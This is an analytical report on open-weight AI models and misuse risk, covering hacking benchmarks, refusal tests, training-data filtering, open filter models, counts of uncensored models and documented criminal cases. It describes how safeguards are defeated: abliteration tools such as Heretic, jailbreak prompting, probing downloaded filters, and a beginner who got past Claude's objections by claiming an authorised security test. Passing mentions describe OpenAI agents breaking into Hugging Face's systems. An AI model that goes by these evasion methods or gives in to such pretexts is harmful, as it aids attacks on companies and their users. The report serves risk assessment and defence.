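| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
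| CAISI | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US government's standards agency, NIST. Its September figure comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The October figures for both years come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

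Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, but on a set of tests CAISI had fixed beforehand, some of them unpublished, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

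The opposite error is also possible. According to the post, people who run private tests often access open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own rented servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developer's published scores.

A lag in months also hides how large the gap in ability is. CAISI estimates ability with a formula from educational testing:

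p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, p is the chance that the model solves the task, and σ is the same function that turns a probe's sum into a probability. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, the formula gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a chance of about 39%.

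A lag of the same number of months can therefore mean a small gap in ability during a quiet period and a large one after a sudden advance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is just over four months older. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in the meantime, and it scored 57% on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

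Open models then improved quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated company attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On the browser test, it never gained full control of the program in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

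GLM-5.3 followed in August. The Straits Times reported that in Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and the newest closed models. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set.

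None of these simulations had defenders trying to stop the attack. They show that a model can get through a weakly protected network once it is inside, which should worry many small organisations. They don't show how often it would succeed against a well-run bank.

### What a short lag means for marginal risk

Once an open model catches up with the best hosted models, an attacker can get the best available help without facing a company's safeguards. This adds little risk if most attackers could already get round those safeguards, but a great deal if the safeguards stopped nearly everyone. So as companies get better at guarding their hosted models, the marginal risk of an equally capable open model rises.

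*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests at Anthropic in which simple methods usually got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, and its staff chose the methods. The finding about GLM-5.3 is believable because government testers had reported similar weaknesses in earlier open models, but the claim that Claude resisted needs more outside testing.

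The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3. After a flaw is found, developers still have to fix it and users have to install the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment with Firefox security fixes that were public in the browser's source code but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A software maker that takes weeks to ship a fix after publishing its code can lose much of the benefit of a four-month head start.

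Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Which of them is right probably depends on whether the defender has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack, as Hugging Face does but most hospitals don't.

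A single developer can do little to lengthen the lag. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If it had waited a year, a rival might well have released a similar model first.

Easy serving software matters most once a capability reaches models that run on a good home computer, because many beginners then have suitable hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre GPUs, which few beginners have. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. A capability therefore spreads first to people who can rent or buy large machines, and some months later to people with a good home computer.

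Price is a weaker barrier than hardware. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised rates, one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But these prices are for hosted access, where the host can keep logs.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Tests of a model as released can understate the risk of publishing its weights, since anyone who has them can train the model further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to account for this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI trained versions to be as capable as it could make them in biology and hacking, to estimate how dangerous the models could become if someone deliberately trained them for harm. It then compared them with o3, its own closed model, and with other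 companies' open-weight models.

The altered versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below "High" in both fields. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's safety policy calls for stronger protection. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance what was available. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

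Independent evidence makes the comparison with other open models plausible. In Epoch AI's index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 and an Alibaba model released the month before scores 145.8, so gpt-oss was not the most capable open model when it came out. The biology result is harder to check, because OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and wanted to release the model.

The result of a worst-case test also depends on the skill and budget of the people who run it. OpenAI has more of both than almost any criminal, so the estimate is cautious for 2025. But the weights will still be in circulation when better training methods and tools exist, and the estimate may then be too low.

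The trial by Hong and colleagues measured what ordinary beginners achieved with unaltered models, while the OpenAI study measured what a model could do after experts had worked on it. Hong and colleagues warn that their result is not an estimate of the worst case. Neither study tested a skilled group that trained a model and then used it in a laboratory.

OpenAI's result applies only to gpt-oss. Several open models have since passed o3 on general ability, so "worse than o3" would no longer describe the best of them. If each new model is compared only with the latest open models, small increases can add up without showing in any single test. Later tests therefore need a fixed baseline, such as the open models of August 2025.

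### Refusals in official tests

CAISI tested when GLM-5.2 refuses requests, using ordinary prompts and publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. The results depended heavily on the type of request. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. On ten longer tasks that asked it to build an attack without saying why, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison.

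Publicly known jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed, so someone who got past a refusal did not always get useful help. But CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because the tests covered only prompting. People who have the weights can also remove the refusals the model learned in training, and research on model internals has made this easier.

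Safeguards in other open models were even less effective. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of the offensive work in the British and American tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but UK AISI found that the refusals barely hindered its evaluation.

CAISI's results were better for a safeguard that protects the user: resistance to prompt injection in the emails and documents an agent reads. None of the 31 published attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2, although attacks designed specifically for the model worked sooner than they did on closed American models. Self-hosting doesn't weaken this protection the way it weakens refusals, because an owner may want to remove refusals to get help with a crime but has no reason to want a model that obeys strangers' emails.

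### Filtering the training data

A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it. Developers can instead try to keep the knowledge out by removing texts on a dangerous subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this with texts related to biological threats. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered data, and compared the models' knowledge.

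The filtered models knew much less about the subject than the others and did about as well on unrelated tests. More important for open weights, they resisted relearning the missing knowledge when the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed after less than a tenth as much.

The likely reason is that the model had no hidden knowledge for the later training to recover. If a model has learned a subject and was then trained to refuse questions about it, a little more training can bring the knowledge back. But a model that never saw the subject has to learn it, which takes suitable texts, computing time and some expertise. Serving frameworks and inspection tools don't remove that work, because hooks can change only what a model computes from its existing weights.

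Filtering failed, however, when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt, because the filtered models could use it to answer questions. Someone who hosts a model can supply such information by connecting the model to a search engine or a folder of documents. The user would still need to find the right documents, as the internet-only group in the laboratory trial had to. A capable model could then explain them, but the trial suggests that explanation alone isn't enough for most beginners to complete the hands-on work.

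Filtering is also less practical for some subjects than for others. The dangerous parts of biology are a small share of what a general assistant needs. Hacking overlaps far more with ordinary work, since text that explains how a flaw lets an intruder in also teaches programmers to fix it. A model trained without that text might write less secure code. Developers also have to choose the filter before an expensive training run, and correcting a mistake may mean repeating the run.

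The models in the experiment were small by 2026 standards. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary science that the filter left in, and only a test on a large model could settle this. On present evidence, filtering training data is the most durable safeguard for open weights in subjects that a developer can separate cleanly. Refusals and other defences are still needed to deal with information that the user supplies.

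### Open filter models

Developers can also publish filter models for operators to run alongside the main model. Meta released Llama Guard for this purpose in December 2023, and in October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies each text according to a policy the operator has written.

A school that runs its own homework assistant could use such a filter to check messages against the school's rules. Its server sends each pupil's message and the rules to the filter, then passes the message to the main model only if the verdict is favourable. The reply goes through the same check before the pupil sees it. The school can change its rules without retraining anything, and no text leaves its machines.

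Adding a filter mainly increases memory use and delay. An eight-billion-parameter filter needs about 4 GB at four bits per weight, on top of the main model, and checking each message takes extra time. A filter also flags some harmless messages and misses some harmful ones. In Google's tests of attack detectors, even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a fifth of the disguised attacks when it judged the text alone, and a smaller open model may well miss more.

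Publishing a filter also helps attackers. Someone who wants to get past the school's filter can download a copy and try different wordings at home until one passes. A company that keeps its filter private can at least see repeated attempts in its logs. But outside researchers can test a public filter and report its weaknesses, and a small organisation gets a filter it could not have built itself.

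People who run a model to misuse it can leave out open filters, as they can any filter. Open filters are still useful to schools, clinics and firms that want to prevent misuse by their own users, and these operators benefit when serving software lets them add a filter with one setting.

### Does quantization weaken refusals?

Most people who run models at home use a quantized copy, and good scores on mathematics or general knowledge don't show whether quantization has weakened its refusals. Suppose a 16-bit model refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests and its 4-bit copy refuses 92. The refusal rate is only four points lower, but the copy answers eight harmful requests instead of four, twice as many.

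CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 does not settle whether compression changes the model's refusals. The agency tested an 8-bit version because Zhipu appears to serve that version to its own customers. It reproduced Zhipu's science and mathematics scores to check that compression had not seriously damaged the model, but it did not compare the refusals of the 8-bit and 16-bit versions. Its safeguard results therefore describe only the 8-bit version, and home users often run 4-bit versions.

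Researchers could test directly, and with little effort, how compression affects refusals. They could give the same harmful requests to the 16-bit original and several compressed copies, with the same prompt template and settings, and count the refusals. They would also need harmless requests that sound alarming, since compression might make a model refuse too much. Makers of compressed copies could publish both counts next to the file size.

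A school or clinic might read a developer's safety results, download a 4-bit copy of the model and assume that the results still apply. Whether they do matters more to such users than to determined attackers, who have more effective ways to defeat a refusal.

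## Recorded misuse of self-hosted models

Case reports show what criminals and state groups have done with open-weight models. A useful report establishes which model they used, where it ran and what it contributed. Where it ran matters because an offender who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company can leave records with that company, just as they could with the provider of a closed model.

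### A propaganda network with its own servers

The best-documented case of self-hosting involves a Russian propaganda network. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes about 300 fake websites the network created that year, most of them posing as local news outlets. The company, which sells threat intelligence, believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury, the GRU paid for the servers that ran his models.

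Some of the evidence that Dougan hosts his own models comes from Dougan himself, who told French television that he did not rely on commercial AI services. A script visible in the interview made calls to Ollama, and a server linked to him showed the login page of Open WebUI, a chat interface for self-hosted models.

Recorded Future was less certain which model he used. Dougan had mentioned an "uncensored" Llama, and one article on a fake site included a stray model reply with a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2023. The company settled on two popular versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the refusals removed. Recorded Future gives their cutoff as March 2023, so the match is only approximate.

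The network mostly used the model to rewrite articles from real news outlets, producing filler in many languages that made the sites look active. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or attracted mentions on social media. People probably prepared the fabricated scandals, deepfakes and staged interviews that spread most widely. The model made visible mistakes, such as beginning some articles with a request for clearer instructions. Recorded Future suspects that removing the model's refusals made it worse at following instructions.

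This case shows misuse of a self-hosted model, but it provides little evidence about whether easy-to-use software contributes to misuse. The man could write scripts and had an intelligence service paying for his servers, so he could probably have run a model of this size without Ollama.

### LameHug and PromptLock

Two pieces of malware from the summer of 2025 often appear in lists of AI-powered attacks, but neither is a recorded case of a crime committed with a self-hosted model.

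CERT-UA, Ukraine's cyber-response team, described the earlier one that July in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). The attackers posed as ministry officials and emailed the malware to government bodies. CERT-UA attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia, according to Cybersecurity Help's *APT28 targets Ukrainian defense sector using AI-powered Lamehug malware*.

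The LameHug malware sent fixed task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, these were one-line Windows commands for collecting documents and information about the computer. A competent programmer could have written such commands into the malware, so the model probably added little to what APT28 could already do.

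CERT-UA, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), says that the LameHug malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service. LameHug therefore involved misuse of an open-weight model on a hosted service. Even at four bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, far too much for an email attachment.

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment). PromptLock used Ollama to run OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which wrote scripts to search a computer, copy files and encrypt them. Infosecurity Magazine reported at the time that ESET had not seen it in any real attack. Researchers at New York University had built it to study the danger, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025).

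According to The Hacker News, ESET explained that the PromptLock malware could connect to a server elsewhere that ran Ollama, so the model did not have to run on the victim's computer. Readers could easily assume that it did, because news reports described the model as running "locally". PromptLock shows that someone can build ransomware around a small self-hosted model, but it had no known victims, so a count of AI-assisted crimes should leave it out.

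### Two hackers whose files became public

In 2026, researchers obtained the working files of two hackers who used AI agents. One relied mainly on an open-weight model and the other on hosted closed models.

The first was a Chinese hacker whose agent misconfigured a file server and exposed his whole operation. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the files. The hacker sent instructions over Telegram, and a DeepSeek model searched for vulnerable servers, downloaded published attack code and tried it. In one session it identified 84 servers running a program with a known flaw, picked one that looked vulnerable, and failed to break in.

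None of the agent's autonomous attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks worked. The model mainly saved time. Unit 42 estimated that it did hundreds of hours of target selection in minutes. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells hosted access, and the article doesn't establish which the hacker used, so the case is evidence about open-weight models but may not involve self-hosting.

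The other hacker, a beginner, broke into at least 14 companies with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*. Claude objected nine times and Codex once, but he got past them by claiming to be running an authorised security test. Claude found the weaknesses, wrote the attack code and ranked the victims by how much ransom they might pay, though there is no sign that he made any money.

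The attacker had stored his tools in a folder on a server he had broken into. The server's owner knew the malware researchers at OALABS and gave them the folder, which held logs of more than 1,000 sessions. The logs contained the attacker's real name because he had asked Claude to improve his CV.

The beginner got further with hosted models than the Chinese hacker's agent did with DeepSeek. But they attacked different targets, and two cases aren't enough to show which kind of model is more useful to criminals.

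### Counting models without refusals

The two Llama versions that Recorded Future suspected are among thousands of modified models on Hugging Face. People make them by training a model on examples that contain no refusals, or by "abliteration", which finds the direction in a model's activations that leads to refusals and suppresses it. Three studies have tried to count these models.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) began with about 1,200 known examples and followed the links between models and their training data. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched names and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) also used keywords, then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results.

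| Study | Latest data | Entries for models | Downloads |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | 11,598 | About 179 million |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | Not counted |

Most of these entries are copies. 10a Labs found 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed versions, which other people had usually made so that the models would run on home computers. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions.

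The two download totals differ mainly because the studies counted different things. The 179 million figure is the average number of downloads per model reported by Lin and colleagues, multiplied by the number of models. About 73 million of those downloads belong to seven general-purpose models from the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. The developers released these seven models with few or no safeguards, and nobody had modified them to remove refusals. Many people use them for ordinary research.

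Sokhansanj's total is closer to what most people would mean by modified models, although his search terms included "roleplay", which may have brought in some models that still refuse unsafe requests. He tested 20 of the modified models, and on average they complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unmodified ones. All the entries he found had 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

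### Why a download is not a misuse

Download counts for models measure use as poorly as those for Ollama. Bots inflate them too, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people adopt open models.

Even a real user of a modified model may be doing nothing wrong. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models described as being for role-play with adult themes, which is often legal, and 413 described as being for help with hacking. Some people who want help with hacking are professional security testers. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July 2026 break-in because the safeguards on Claude models had blocked its staff, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

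A single download can also lead to a great deal of harm. Lin and colleagues describe Muah.AI, a paid role-play site with more than 14,000 active users. It offered two modified models under new names, each of which might appear in Hugging Face's figures as one download. One was a version that Recorded Future thinks the Russian network may use. Other investigators had reported that the site offered role-play involving child sexual abuse. The site banned such prompts and began removing them, but users found ways around the rules.

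Programs built on modified models are better evidence of intent, but researchers disagree about how many are malicious. 10a Labs found 1,643 on the code-sharing site GitHub and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. It used a language model to classify them and did not check the results against human judgments. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read the code and descriptions of 229 such programs. The professionals judged most of them harmless and 14, or 6%, malicious. Those 14 offered role-play or stories with sexual or otherwise offensive content, and one imitated Hitler. The studies cover different periods and define "malicious" differently, but the gap is large enough that the 25% figure could mislead if quoted alone. Most programs in the 10a Labs sample seem to have attracted little notice. They have an average of seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

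### How cases come to light

A company that hosts a model can search its own logs for misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-backed espionage group had used Claude, and in 2026 it disclosed that others had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News points out that Anthropic could discover the second case partly because it runs the models itself. Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them.

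Nobody has a comparable view of how self-hosted models are used, so investigators depend on evidence from victims and on offenders' mistakes. Dougan showed his script on television, and the Chinese hacker's agent exposed his files. Investigators obtained LameHug because the attackers had to send it to their victims.

Careful offenders are less likely to leave such evidence, and some kinds of misuse leave hardly any. Malware that calls a model contains the model's name or a server's address, but a phishing email contains only text. If someone removes the obvious slips, a reader can't tell whether a model wrote the email, let alone which one.

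Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals misuse hosted models and another 1,000 misuse self-hosted ones. If 5% of the hosted cases become public but only 0.2% of the self-hosted ones do, newspapers will report 50 hosted cases and two self-hosted ones. Hosting would look 25 times as dangerous, although both were misused equally often. Even with 10,000 self-hosting criminals, newspapers would report only 20 of their cases.

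The small number of recorded cases of self-hosted misuse is therefore not evidence that such misuse is rare. The many recorded cases involving hosted models don't show that hosting is riskier either, since each may reflect a company detecting misuse and acting on it. Companies also decide what to publish, so a host that never publishes its findings can look safer than one that does.

### Why offenders use services that can watch them

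Capable offenders still use hosted models, even though self-hosting leaves so little evidence, partly because hosted models are usually better. The modified Llama could rewrite news articles, sometimes badly, whereas Claude could carry out most of a break-in for someone who barely knew how to do it.

The risk of being watched may also seem small to attackers. The beginner got past ten objections with the excuse that he was doing a security test. Logs identify an account, but it may belong to someone else. The beginner, for example, was using a copy of Claude Code taken from a Czech developer. Markovic reported that other attackers hijack exposed models and use them at their victims' expense.

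Self-hosting a model can increase the risk that malware is noticed or traced. The malware has to contact the model from the victim's computer, and if the model is on the attacker's own server, the connection gives investigators an address to trace. Traffic to a popular service such as Hugging Face attracts less suspicion. This may be why APT28 used a public service, though it surely had the skill to run a 32-billion-parameter model itself.

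Offenders who want a model without refusals have fewer hosted options. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one such model among 529 on OpenRouter. But specialist companies also sell access to uncensored models, which customers can use without their own hardware or technical skill. Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one, according to 10a Labs.

Self-hosting makes the most sense for jobs like Dougan's. He needed a steady supply of mediocre text, and a Western company would probably have banned him for producing it. He also complained in January 2025 that Western models were biased against the Russian view.

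Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that used models without safeguards, and 71% of them also offered closed models or models with safeguards. Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which researchers drafted basic ransomware with an uncensored model and improved it with a more capable model that had safeguards. If a criminal did this, the company running the more capable model would see only the later stage, which might look like ordinary programming.

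### Evidence about easy tools

Even a complete list of cases would not show how many offenders needed easy-to-use software, because investigators would also have to know what each person could have done without it.

Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three criminal forums and found 32 about models without safeguards. Twenty advertised ready-made services. In the other 12, experienced members explained how to build a private substitute, and one shared a script for a self-hosted chatbot that would write malicious code. Some offenders evidently lack the skill to run a model alone, and others are willing to help them. But the posts don't show how many readers followed the instructions or committed a crime afterwards. The search relied on the names of known models, so it would have missed a post that mentioned only Ollama.

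10a Labs has better data on abliteration, a technique for removing a model's refusals. Before November 2025, people who used it typically had to understand a model's internals and write code with TransformerLens, the inspection library. A free program called Heretic then reduced the work to one command. The number of new modified models rose from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

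Heretic produced a little over half of the new models, so it can't account for the whole rise. Other or unknown methods produced about 150 a month, well above the earlier average. Some Heretic users would also have managed with the older tools. But the number of people publishing such models grew from roughly 640 to 1,055, so Heretic probably brought in newcomers. Anyone could already download such models, so the effect on crime may have been much smaller than the effect on the number of models.

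The evidence on Ollama is weaker. The number of GitHub programs that use modified models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025, and 43% of them mention Ollama in their instructions. 10a Labs links this growth to Ollama's catalogue because the growth began before Heretic appeared. But AI coding assistants were also making every kind of program quicker to write during that period. Researchers could check for this effect by counting GitHub programs that use ordinary open-weight models. If their number rose just as fast, something other than demand for modified models drove the increase.

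Seized computers and court records could come closest to answering the question. A disk may show when the owner installed Ollama, which models they downloaded, what they asked and whether they had tried to run a model before. Easy programs probably made a difference if most offenders had failed with harder software and succeeded soon after installing one, but probably mattered little if most had written their own scripts, as Dougan did. Police forces could record these details in the same way for every case and publish the totals without naming anyone.
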